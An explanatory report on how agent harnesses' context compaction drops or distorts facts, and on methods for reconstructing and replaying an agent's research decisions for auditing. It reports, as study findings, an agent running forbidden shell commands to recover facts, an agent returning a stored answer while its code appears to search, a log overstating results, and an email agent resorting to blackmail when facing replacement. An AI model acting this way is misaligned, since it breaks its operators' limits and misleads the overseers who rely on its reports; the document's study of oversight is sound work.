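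Agents often have some link to their past besides the summary, which the argument assumes is the only one. Many harnesses keep the last few turns word for word, and B's crash log may still be on disk. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) ran an agent whose final prompt asked for ten facts that had long since left its context. The agent searched the harness's session files and recovered all ten, although its instructions forbade shell commands. But it could tell from the prompt that something was missing, whereas the agent in the example would have no cue to look for B after the second summary.

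### How hearsay becomes fact

Losses of certainty and source are easier to count than lost alternatives, because a grader can compare a claim before and after storage. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) uses "standing" to mean whether a claim was asserted, hedged or rumored, who it came from, and when it held. In an earlier study of memory writes, the entries that a system stores for later use, Kwon found that 55% of writes based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

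Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Each test conversation included an early remark that a colleague named Alice was an administrator, which had once been true, though she now had only viewer access. Both products stored the correction when the conversation included it. Without it, both recorded her promotion as fact in all four sessions, with no sign that the remark was casual or out of date. An agent that used this memory to handle access requests granted every request that exceeded her real access but that the stored role allowed.

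Four invented sessions are a very small sample, but a research agent takes in a lot of this kind of material, such as forum comments and its own guesses after half-finished runs. The agent could save a comment that a method "apparently doesn't scale" to memory as "the method doesn't scale" and then rule out a direction that nobody has tested.

### Long chains of summaries

Saha's experiment tested what happens over many compactions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited 64 source files in sixteen phases, and the harness compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. The agent also received ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, and had to include them in its report at the end.

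In the first run, the agent saw the facts once, in a file that the experimenter then deleted. The harness compacted the context 108 times, and 106 of the summaries, including the first, left out the facts. The other two came after a search that happened to bring the facts back into the context. The next summary left them out again.

In the second run, the harness put all ten facts back into the context each of the 138 times the agent resumed after a compaction. The summarizer therefore had the facts in its input, but the first three summaries omitted them, 53 of the next 63 included them, and the last 72 omitted them. No summary in either run included only some of the ten. The agent's final report was complete because the harness had supplied the facts from its own store.

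Saha has no full explanation for the change after summary 66. With one run per condition, the exact pattern may not repeat, and the conditions were unfavorable to the summaries. The facts had no bearing on the files, so the summarizer had less reason to keep them than to keep a hypothesis the agent was still testing. In the second run, the harness kept supplying the facts, which may have given the summarizer a reason to drop them. Still, the run shows that a fact can survive dozens of summaries and then disappear permanently. An investigator who finds the reason for a choice in one summary therefore can't assume that the agent still had that reason later.

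The harness did not restore the audit plan, and in the second run the plan degraded too. The agent skipped two phases, made up a new numbering, and at one point was working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206" of an audit with sixteen phases and 64 files. The summaries carried the invented numbering forward. The error was even plainer in a pilot with only two compactions, where the first summary included a claim that the agent had maintained all ten facts but none of the facts themselves.

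Sometimes the harness gets no proper summary. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training campaign for an agent that works in a Linux terminal. The harness requested summaries too long for the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and it fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limit. There was no control run, so other changes during training may have added to the increase. The campaign kept producing trajectories and rewards throughout, so there was no obvious sign of the fault.

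Such a failure can mislead someone reading the log. An agent that runs the same experiment three times looks committed to that line of work, but it may have lost the first two results.

### Decisions that the summarizer writes

Compression can also add to a choice. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. The model writing the summary therefore has to work out where the task should go, during a step that looks like housekeeping. If the first summary in the example also contained "Next: build tools for A", the agent may have built those tools at step 5 because the summarizer added that instruction.

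Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an agent framework, on tasks in simulated phone and office apps. A judge model looked for a source for each entry in what the environment had returned and in the previous summary. It found none for 21.0% of the entries listed as decisions and 67.7% of the open to-do items. These shares are upper limits, because the judge often misses support that exists. The agent's own reasoning also did not count as a source, so an entry without one could be a plan that the agent had made and the summary repeated correctly, rather than something the summarizer invented.

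Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still had about four such entries. The summarizer may therefore have introduced a decision that appears in the fifth summary, so an investigator should check whether it appears in the steps before that summary.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the environment's outputs and three contradicted them. The failures came from only ten scenarios, and counting each pattern once per scenario leaves 15 of 19. The study did not trace successful runs. Agents presumably follow their summaries in those too, so the figure measures how much agents rely on summaries, not how often that reliance does harm.

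### When forgetting does little harm

There is evidence that agents can do without most of their old reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed up to 80% of the reasoning blocks after each step, choosing those most predictable to a second model. They kept every action, tool call and observation. On 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, the average reward of DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 0.699 to 0.718.

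The increase is weak evidence that forgetting old reasoning helps. The agent did better on 102 tasks, worse on 82 and the same on 76, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six. All of the gain came from the 60 security tasks, where the reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. On the other 200 tasks, the reward fell by about 0.044 on average. The result does support the claim that an agent can lose most of its old reasoning without its overall reward falling much.

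Smaller tests in the same study suggest when an agent's reasoning can be deleted safely. Deleting all the reasoning from a fixed point in a task lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest reasoning left the score unchanged. Deleting the reasoning also made no difference once the agent had written the relevant code to disk. Across ordinary runs, agents later had to rederive something or plan again 67.3% of the time when a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and 36.2% of the time when it was also in code, files or tool outputs.

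Other results are consistent with this. Saha ran an agent on one coding task twelve times. The harness compacted the context at least once in each run, and the agent passed the tests every time. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to keep a running summary, and its score on multi-step questions fell only from 82.4 to 78.9 as the input grew from 7,000 to 1.75 million tokens.

None of this shows that the reasons for a choice survived, because a score measures what the agent produced. An agent can continue with option A using A's code and results, without remembering why it rejected option B. Code on disk shows which option the agent took, but little about why it rejected the others. So forgetting harms the agent's work least in the same situations where the reasons can be lost without anyone noticing.

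If the summary is the same whether B crashed or failed a proper test, and the agent never returns to B, it does equally well in both cases and its score can't show which one happened. Benchmarks also set the goal in advance, while in research the choice of goal is part of what someone wants to check. A careful paper on A can score high even if B was the better explanation. To find out whether the agent still has its reasons for dropping B, a tester would have to ask it about B and compare the answer with the log.

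### Labelled fields

The simplest remedy is to write the parts of a choice in a form that compression is less likely to remove. Ordinary prose did not work in a pilot by Kwon. A model restored the missing hedges in eight of ten notes, mostly in parentheses, but the compressor removed them again and no outcome changed.

Kwon then compared two ways of writing the same information. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its source and certainty in parentheses and once with them in labelled fields:

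- CLAIM: what the note asserts
- SOURCE: who or what it came from
- CERTAINTY: asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified
- AS_OF: when it held

The same model compressed both versions alongside the same unrelated notes, reducing eight notes to 25 words or to 12. A separate model call, given only the stored result, then judged whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with its qualification, or was missing. Kwon repeated the test on 60 new claims after registering a prediction.

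| Model and claims | Standing kept, fields | Standing kept, parentheses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, first 60 | 30.3% | 14.4% | +15.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5, first 60 | 56.1% | 40.8% | +15.3 |
| Haiku 4.5, new 60 | 28.6% | 13.1% | +15.6 |

The effect is consistent, but even the better format lost a claim's standing between 44% and 71% of the time. With the 25-word limit on Haiku, the compressor dropped 45% of the claims in fields and 52% of those in parentheses. The format made a larger difference to how many claims became bare facts, which happened to 11% of those in fields and 28% of those in parentheses. A label on B would therefore make "untested" less likely to turn into "did not work", but would do less to keep B in the summary.

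When Kwon varied the format one feature at a time, labels helped on both models, but extra length didn't help on either. The test showed no clear difference between fields and full sentences that gave the source and certainty. With fields, though, a program can check whether each one is filled in.

These results apply to very tight limits, and with more room the difference was small. Kwon wrote the claims, and both models come from one company. The fields also did worse when sources disagreed, because two conflicting sources had to share one slot. That is a drawback for research, where a small experiment may favor B while a published paper counts against it. Kwon did not test a field for the status of a line of work, such as "B: untested, run crashed for lack of memory", though that would be a natural extension.

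### Stored probabilities

Liao and colleagues store several possible conclusions side by side, each with a probability. After B's crash, memory might hold "B is wrong" at 0.3 and "B needs more memory" at 0.6, and the agent would see both whenever it looked B up. New evidence of strength $\Delta$ in favor of a conclusion raises its probability $p$ to

$$
p' = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big).
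$$

The cap of 0.99 prevents any conclusion from becoming certain. The system also keeps the earlier values, so an investigator could see how the agent's stored belief changed.

The formula treats each observation as independent evidence, but failed runs often aren't independent. Suppose the agent runs B three more times on the same machine, every run crashes, and the model misreads each crash as support of strength 0.3 for "B is wrong". The stored probability rises from 0.30 to 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, although all the crashes have the same cause and none of them tested B. The stored probabilities depend on how the model interprets the evidence, so they preserve doubt only if the model had some when it recorded them.

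The system may also omit untested ideas, because it saves space by storing only conclusions that some observation has supported. C, which the agent deferred without testing, might have no entry. Liao and colleagues report that the system had the best average results among the methods they compared on benchmarks of long conversations and simulated household tasks, but neither benchmark involves choosing between research directions.

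### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

Min and Chen's remedy is to delete every entry for which the judge finds no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. However, it could make the record of B less accurate. The judge checks where an entry came from, not whether its conclusion follows, so it could keep "B did not work" because the crash is a source of sorts. At the next compaction, the previous summary would count as a second source. "B untested, retry with a smaller batch" could be deleted, because it is an open to-do item and the method kept only 28.5% to 64.9% of those. The method also can't restore B once it has been dropped, because it only deletes entries.

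In Min and Chen's data, entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time and entries without one 90.6%, so having a source is only weak evidence that an entry is true.

Chen and colleagues check a summary against what the agent does next. While one model writes the summary, the agent keeps working with its full context. A judge then uses those new steps to check whether the summary preserves the agent's plan and the facts the steps relied on. If something is missing, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it. Accuracy rose by up to 8.8 percentage points. The check suits Tom's case because the agent's next step with the full context was to continue verifying him.

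It protects deferred work much less well. While the summary was being written, the agent completed an average of only 2.1 steps in the browsing tasks and 3.7 in the coding tasks. Chen and colleagues found that most compaction errors show up within three steps, but their tasks were much shorter than a research project. An idea the agent plans to return to tomorrow won't appear in its next three steps, so the judge has no evidence that the summary left it out. B would be safe from being dropped only if the agent had been about to run it again.

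A check designed for research directions would list every alternative in the history and require the summary to include each one, with its status and the step that supports that status. Such a check is close to keeping a structured record of the whole decision, and the studies above did not test it. If the harness saved the original history, an investigator can make the same comparison after the run. In the example, the comparison would show that B crashed at step 3, appeared as a failure in the summary at step 4, and was missing from the summary that the agent had when it wrote its report.

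## Reconstructing the choice from the records

To find out what happened to B, an investigator can follow one line through the log and two summaries. Explaining why the run ended in A takes more work, because the investigator also has to know which other options were open at each step and what the model could see of them. The work has six stages:

1. Write down the choice to be explained.
2. Copy the records before anything changes them.
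3. Rebuild what the model could see at each step.
4. List every branch and what became of it.
5. Link each artifact (a file, plot, table or result) to the step that produced it.
6. Mark the steps that may have changed the outcome, so that someone can test them.

The order matters because an investigator who skips the third stage, for example, will treat B as an open option at step 5, even though the model's only information about B was a note that it did not work.

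### The question and the records

The investigator should first describe the choice in terms that can be checked against the records, such as "The run ended in a report on A, after one weak result for A, one crashed test of B and no test of C." An investigator who instead asks "Why did the agent find A more convincing than B?" is assuming a comparison that never took place.

The question should also allow for small technical choices. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble recovering what the agent had chosen and why. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000. A third lost a whole experiment to one wrong if-statement and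 noticed only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field.

A mistake like the sample limit can decide which direction an agent takes. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, and the agent compares it with the old method on separate samples. The new method will show no gain about 44% of the time with 20 samples for each method, but less than 0.1% of the time with 2,000. With the smaller samples, an agent could easily record a negative result and drop a good idea.

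The investigator should copy the records before asking the agent anything. If the agent answers questions in its old workspace, it may also update its notes, mixing explanations written afterwards with notes from the run. Files dated after the end of the run are a warning sign.

The copy should include every version of the instructions, the harness's settings and the logs of any sub-agents. In Atlas, for example, the research system that Suh and colleagues built after their interviews, the agent is instructed not to count a technical failure as a result about the hypothesis, but also not to retry the same experiment. An agent following these instructions would correctly note that B crashed and never run it again. An investigator who hadn't seen them might conclude that the agent had lost interest in B.

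### Records that nobody can read

People can't read some of the surviving records. OpenAI describes its encrypted compaction item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Someone who has only this item can tell that compaction happened, but not whether it preserved B's status.

If whoever ran the agent logged the uncompressed history separately, an investigator can use it to see what the model had just before compaction, and so what the item could have preserved. The compacted window may also contain items kept from the earlier one, and the model certainly still had any that are ordinary messages. If the agent later uses a detail correctly without looking it up, the detail probably survived, and if it repeats a finished experiment, the result was probably lost.

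An investigator with access to the original account could also question the model. Developers normally pass the compaction item back to the model with the next message, so the investigator could send a copy of the item with a question added. The question should be open, such as "List every line of work and its status", because mentioning B would give the model a cue it didn't have during the run. The answer would indicate what the model can recover from the item when prompted, but not what it took into account at step 5, and it might vary between attempts. The reconstruction should mark anything these methods don't settle as "unknown".

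Anthropic's compaction block contains a summary that people can read, but *Preserved thinking*, also from Anthropic, explains that the API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which people can't read. On four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a reasoning block works only for the account that created it or a linked one. If an outside auditor sends the transcript back to the model from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the model continues without it.

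Anthropic also checks that nothing before a reasoning block has changed. It introduced the check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and applies it to all accounts on its newest models and to newer accounts on some others. An investigator who corrects the line about B in a summary and keeps the later turns will either get an error or have to let the API drop the reasoning from those turns. A replay with one corrected line may therefore also lack reasoning that was in the original run.

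In the Inspect evaluation framework, the operator's settings determine what survives compaction. According to UK AISI, the automatic setting tries the provider's own compaction first and falls back on a summary written by a model. A run with an OpenAI model can therefore leave encrypted items unless the operator chose the summary option beforehand.

The software that runs agents varies just as much. In *Session Compaction*, a July 2026 proposal for a protocol that connects agents to other programs, benbrandt notes that some systems provide a readable summary, while others signal only that compaction has started and finished. The proposal would add a standard entry for compaction to the session history. Even then, the displayed summary would not show everything the model received, which might also include developer instructions, retained messages and encrypted data.

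### What the model could see

If the harness saved each prompt as the model received it, the third stage mostly consists of reading those prompts. Otherwise, the investigator has to rebuild them by repeating what the harness and the provider did. The investigator starts with the instructions, adds each event in order, removes tool results where the rules called for clearing them, and replaces the earlier turns with the summary at each compaction. The investigator then marks each piece of evidence that bears on the choice as visible, gone or unknown at each step.

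Token counts can help check the rebuilt prompt. If it comes to 120,000 tokens and the provider reported 80,000 for the same request, the reconstruction contains about 40,000 tokens that the model didn't receive. A sudden drop in the reported context size can also reveal an unrecorded compaction, since the figure commonly falls after one, as benbrandt notes.

The easiest mistake here is to assume the agent still had evidence it had already lost, for instance by writing that at step 5 it knew B was untested and ignored this. The agent's wording often reveals the mistake. If its later messages repeat that B "did not work" and never mention memory, it was probably working from the summary.

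A reconstruction can also leave out something the model had. If the agent cites an exact figure that appears nowhere in the rebuilt context, it may have come from a memory file, an encrypted item or reasoning that the investigator can't read. The agent may also have made the figure up, so the investigator should search the full history for it before deciding.

### Branches and what became of them

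The final report is a poor source for the list of branches because it may cover only the ones that did well. An auditor also needs to search plans, visible reasoning, failed jobs, abandoned code and sub-agents' logs. The list should record what happened to each branch and where the evidence is.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this rule to 800 research runs. The AI agent that judged the runs had to back each problem it reported with a log line, a file name, a piece of code or an exact number. Under such a rule, B's entry would read "test crashed at step 3, out-of-memory error in the log". Nobody could change it to "ruled out", because there is no negative result to cite.

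No search can recover an alternative that the agent never wrote down. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, the trajectory contains nothing to compare with the one it pursued. An expert can suggest explanations that the agent missed, but they belong in a separate list because there is no evidence that the agent considered them.

Atlas draws the list of branches as a tree, with the research goal at the root and one turn of the agent's work at each node below it. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each one ruled out. Selecting a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal and which artifacts the step used or produced. Across 28 runs that averaged 84 minutes, a tree had about 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out ones.

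These three labels would not fit B well, because the agent neither ruled B out on evidence nor planned to come back to it. An investigator needs at least one more label, for a branch whose test failed before it could give a result.

### Where the recorded reasons come from

The harness in Atlas takes the agent through repeated cycles of exploring, choosing a focus, analyzing, experimenting and reflecting, and has it record its reasons in a decision block as it goes. This is better than asking for an explanation after the run, because the agent writes each reason before it knows how the run will end.

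But the agent writes these blocks on demand, and the instructions influence what goes into them. When choosing a focus, it has to explain why its choice beats the runner-up for the research goal. That makes it less likely to write "I picked A because the code already existed", even if this was what tipped the balance. (The instructions for experiments are better in this respect. An agent that tests an easier hypothesis in place of a more central one has to record the one it passed over.)

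The instructions also ask for two or three deferred options, unless only one path is plausible. An agent can meet this requirement by inventing alternatives after it has chosen. Some of the 22 deferred options in an average run may have been added this way, and a reader can't tell from the tree which ones the agent seriously considered.

The agent reads its earlier reflections before it picks the next angle, so a written reason can affect later choices even if it had no effect on the choice it describes. In the reflection phase, the agent also rewrites a digest of what it has established and ruled out, removing anything it considers out of date. An investigator should therefore look for the reason in the block from the original turn and treat the digest as a later version.

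Some choices that look like the agent's come from its instructions. One participant in the comparison study noticed that the agent had proposed four or five hypotheses and selected only two to evaluate. The instructions for the study runs were to generate exactly four hypotheses in each cycle and select two, so the agent's only choice at the selection step was which two to evaluate.

### What the Atlas comparison measured

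For that study, Suh and colleagues recruited 14 researchers. Each submitted two research goals and later reviewed one run per goal, one in Atlas and the other in a chat panel with a document viewer. They spent about 20 minutes on tasks, half of which resemble an auditor's work, such as marking where the agent shifted direction, or finding a decision they would have made differently and judging whether the reasoning behind it was sound. They then rated their experience.

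| Measure (median) | Chat and viewer | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency, 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, 0 to 20 (lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants said that Atlas was better for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and all felt more confident about what to do next. Atlas had a smaller advantage for connecting the agent's work to the research goal, and five participants rated both interfaces the same on this. Three preferred the chat panel for keeping their place.

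Both interfaces included the full transcript, which named the deferred and ruled-out options, but participants often couldn't find those options in a long chat. A complete log can evidently be hard to use even when all of it is readable.

The ratings don't show that participants understood the runs correctly. One statement they rated was "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made," and someone who believed a false reason would agree with it as strongly as someone who believed a true one. Nobody checked the participants' explanations against what had caused the choices, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show better verification. People act on such reasons. One interviewee from the earlier study followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent laid out the options with a rationale.

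The runs that participants reviewed in Atlas were also smaller, with an average of 151 artifacts compared with 190 in the chat condition, mostly because they had fewer papers. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it may have made the Atlas runs a little easier to review and so affected the workload result.

One encouraging anecdote about accuracy comes from the six participants who went on to use Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. But two participants looked for the reasoning behind branching decisions and found only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues now suggest recording the criteria behind each decision as well.

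### Linking artifacts to steps

Once the branches are listed, the investigator has to establish which step produced each result. The code left at the end of a run can be misleading. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to search for the best error-correction scheme for a quantum computer. Its final program contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The search ran only if someone changed a setting, which nobody did during the evaluation. Anyone who read the code without checking which part had run would have concluded that this search produced the submitted answer. The stored answer probably came from a search in an earlier session, so the investigator should trace it to that session.

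Mismatches between the code and the described method seem to be common. Fei and colleagues' judge found them in 72% of the 800 runs.

Discarded code causes the opposite problem. In the example, the agent tested A at step 1 with existing code and built better tools at step 5. An investigator who looks only at the final tools may conclude that the early test was careful, when it used much cruder code. If rerunning the final code gives a different result from the one in the log, the two versions probably differ, although randomness in the experiment can have the same effect. The commit that was current at step 1 is the one to examine.

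Provenance graphs can do much of this linking. They show the steps of a run and its artifacts as points, joined by arrows from each artifact to the steps that used it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, build such a graph after the run, from the raw log alone. For each artifact $e_j$, their system collects identifying strings $K(e_j)$, such as a file name or a web address. It then looks at the arguments of each later tool call $c_i$ and draws an arrow to that call's step $a_i$ if one of those strings appears there:

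$$
e_j \to a_i \quad \text{if} \quad K(e_j) \cap \mathrm{refs}(c_i) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ j < i.
$$

Weaker matches, such as a value that appears in one result and again in a later call, are only candidate links. A language model can suggest corrections, and the system rejects any that would make a step depend on something produced after it. Links from exact matches, weak matches and the model remain distinguishable, so an investigator can rely on the exact ones and check the rest by hand. It is still unclear how often the links are wrong. Wu and colleagues have annotated 10 runs with 234 correct links and call the early results promising, but their full evaluation was still under way.

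*Graph of Trace* (2026) describes a system that builds its graph while the research agent works. The research agent reports each subtask it completes, and a separate monitor agent turns the reports into a graph. The graph therefore depends on what the research agent reports. If it doesn't report B's crashed run because the subtask was never completed, B may be missing from the graph.

A third system, PROV-AGENT, records provenance through the software that runs the agent, so someone has to set it up in advance. Suh and colleagues describe a record that covers prompts, model calls, actions and data. The saved prompts would help with the third stage too, since they show what the model received.

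A dependency graph does not record the agent's reasons. In the example, it would connect the code for A to A's result, and that result to the report. B would appear as a crashed run whose output nothing used. C would probably not appear, because the agent never ran anything for it. The investigator would learn that the report rests on A alone, but not why the agent left B. The crash affected later steps through a sentence that the model read, and no tool call passed that sentence on, so the graph would not show the connection. Treating each summary as an artifact would fill part of this gap by adding an arrow from B's error log to the first summary and another from that summary to step 5. The second arrow would show that the summary was available at step 5, but not that it changed what the agent did.

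Similarly, an arrow from a file to a step may mean only that a script loaded the file, not that the model saw its contents.

### The reconstruction table

The investigator can now combine the records. In the table below, A is the position encoding, B the length of the training texts and C attention, as before. The stated reasons are invented to complete the example. The harness keeps no recent turns after a compaction, and the second compaction comes at step 8, just before the agent writes its report.

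| Step | What the model can see | Options in view | Stated reason | What follows in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent tests A | Task, existing code for A | A, B, C | "Code for A is ready to run" | A gets the first test |
| 2. Weak result for A | Same, plus the result | A, B, C | "Inconclusive, try B next" | The agent starts B |
| 3. B's run crashes | Same, plus B's error log | A, B, C | "B crashed, untested" | No second run of B |
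| 4. First compaction | Afterwards, the task and a summary with "B did not work" | A, C | None | No further mention of the crash |
| 5. Agent builds tools for A | Task and summary | A, C | "A is the best lead so far" | More work on A is now easier |
| 6. Agent defers C | Same, plus the new tools | A, C | "C needs new code, return later" | No test of C |
| 7. Agent plans its report | Same, plus the note on C | A, with C deferred | "A has the strongest evidence" | The plan covers only A |
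| 8. Second compaction | Afterwards, the task and a summary of A and C | A, with C deferred | None | The report omits B |

The reason stated at step 7 is the one most likely to appear in the final report, and it is technically true. But the evidence for A is one weak result, and A looks best only because the agent has no results for B or C. Calling A the best lead at step 5 was reasonable given what the model could see, although it looks careless to someone reading the full log.

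Stated reasons need checking even when they are specific. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that worked on six mathematical problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference. By the fourth attempt the average was −2.03, mainly because a fluid-flow problem stood at −12.1. The agent identified this problem in its log as the dominant one. It made one more attempt at the problem, wrote that the data limited further progress, and turned to another problem on which it already beat the reference. Raising that score from +0.38 to +0.79 raised the average only to −1.96. A gain of 0.41 on the fluid-flow problem, about 3% of its deficit, would have raised the average by the same amount.

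Fei and colleagues treat this as misallocated effort, and they may be right. But moving on was sensible if the data really did prevent any progress, and the log alone doesn't show whether it did. The same log lists five of the six problems as beaten when its scores show four, which is a reason to check the claim about the data. A reconstruction should record the agent's stated reason and what it did next, and mark the switch for testing.

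In the A/B/C example, the steps to mark are step 1 and steps 3 to 6, where an option either changed status without new evidence about it or became easier to pursue than the others. An investigator who marks only steps with a lot of visible reasoning would probably choose step 7 and miss the crash and the summary. Step 7 is still worth including as a comparison, since a test might show that it mattered more than expected.

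For each marked step, the investigator notes whether a saved state exists from just before it and what a test would change, such as giving B's run more memory or correcting the summary to "B crashed, untested". The table shows only the order of events, so the investigator has to replay the run to find out whether a step changed the chance of ending in A.

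## Testing which steps changed the outcome

A replay lets an investigator test experimentally whether a step changed the outcome of a finished run. To test the summary at step 4, the investigator restores the state saved just after that compaction, makes many copies of it, and corrects the line about B in half of them. The agent then continues from every copy. The investigator records whether each continuation ends in A, B or C and compares the two halves, which are called arms.

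Continuations from the unchanged summary are as important to the test as continuations from the corrected one. The original run ended in A, but 32% of continuations from the same misleading summary would have ended in B or C. A single corrected run that ends in B is therefore weak evidence that the correction changed the outcome.

### Resampling one chain of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on text alone. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers.

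A fresh continuation often begins with a sentence that means the same as the original, so it reveals little about what would have happened without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations that began with a different meaning, according to a model that measures similarity. Let $S$ be the original sentence, $T$ its replacement, and $A_S$ and $A'_S$ the final answers with and without $S$. Then

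$$
\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_S \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A_S)\,\big].
$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. It doesn't show the direction of a change, so for a choice between lines of work, the difference in the share of continuations that end in A is easier to interpret.

The same filter matters for the summary in the A/B/C example. Suppose the summarizer, given the same history, writes "B did not work" half the time and records the crash correctly the other half. The chance of ending in A is 0.52 before the summary and 0.68 after the misleading version, so it must be 0.36 after the accurate one. Rerunning the summarizer without a filter shows an effect of 0.16, because half of the new summaries repeat the mistake, while comparing the two versions directly shows an effect of 0.32.

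In the mathematics problems, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or calculated. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning first led toward 20, four for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit's leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once, they did not see this jump, because the model had not yet done the calculation it had just planned.

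These results come from 20 solutions by one fairly small model, on problems selected because the model could get them right or wrong. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on four larger models, found that an idea often returns after it is removed. It tested an email agent that learns it will be replaced and may resort to blackmail. When the researchers replaced a sentence once, every type of sentence looked about equally important. Planning sentences stood out only when they looked at continuations in which the idea never came back.

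The next compaction could also undo an investigator's correction to the summary at step 4 by turning "B crashed, untested" back into "B did not work". Reporting how often the correction survived helps, but discarding the continuations that lost it would bias the result, since the correction may survive mostly when the agent is already working on B.

### Replaying tools, files and an outside world

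Copying the text of a chain of reasoning restores it completely, but an agent's state also includes its files, its running programs and whatever its tools can reach. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a sandbox forkable if any fixed sequence of actions gives the same distribution of results from a restored copy as from the original. They trained coding agents by replaying the agents' decisions, and rejected tasks that failed a consistency check over three reruns.

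In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) checked each restored state more strictly. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Before changing anything, their software repeats every recorded action and confirms that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent finish the run five times. As a control, which they call a placebo, it repeats the agent's own action at that step and lets the agent finish another five times.

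The experiment used 62 failed runs, all on tasks the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, counting the recorded one. Even so, when the software repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who changed an irrelevant step and had no control arm could have attributed that entire success rate to the change.

Research agents rarely work in such a controlled environment. They search the live web, share computing clusters and sometimes send messages. An investigator can supply saved responses only while a continuation makes the same requests as the original run, which may not be long. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents by removing the agent's chosen action at the first step. Over the next three steps, the original and changed runs chose the same page element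 only 22% to 28% of the time. Ordinary randomness may account for some of that divergence, but whatever the cause, matching the runs step by step becomes meaningless, so the investigator has to compare their final outcomes.

Replaying a run can't restore the people who took part in it either. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes replays of conversations that keep the user's recorded messages fixed. If the agent says something new, the user's next message may no longer fit what the agent said.

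The investigator should set the categories for endings in advance, such as A, B, C and "other", and whoever sorts the reports shouldn't know which arm they came from. The categories should be based on meaning rather than wording, since two reports on the position encoding may share few phrases. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* with a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. A method that matches option numbers would treat the cautious choice and the reckless one as the same.

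### What to change, and what a change measures

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five changes that an investigator can make at a step. In the example, they would look like this:

- redraw the agent's action, by letting it decide again what to test first;
- force a particular action, such as testing B first;
- replace a tool's result, such as B's crash log;
- edit the history, such as the line about B in the summary;
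- switch to another model from that step on.

The researcher needs a result to replace the crash log. If she invents one, the test will show only how the agent responds to an invented result. To get a real one, someone has to run B with more memory, which would also show whether B explains the failure. She may care more about that than about why the agent dropped B.

Redrawing an action also lets the agent decide every later step again. From the state before step 1, 60% of continuations end somewhere other than A, compared with only 32% from the state before step 5. Step 1 therefore seems to have the largest effect, because more of the run comes after it. Shah deals with this by looking for the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the example, the step selected would depend on the number of replays per step. With 20 replays, the rule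 would typically select step 6, where the agent defers C, and with 100 it would select step 7, where the agent plans its report.

This finds the last point at which the run could still have ended differently, but step 7 raised the chance of A by only 0.08. To measure each step's contribution, the investigator should compare the state just before the step with the state just after it.

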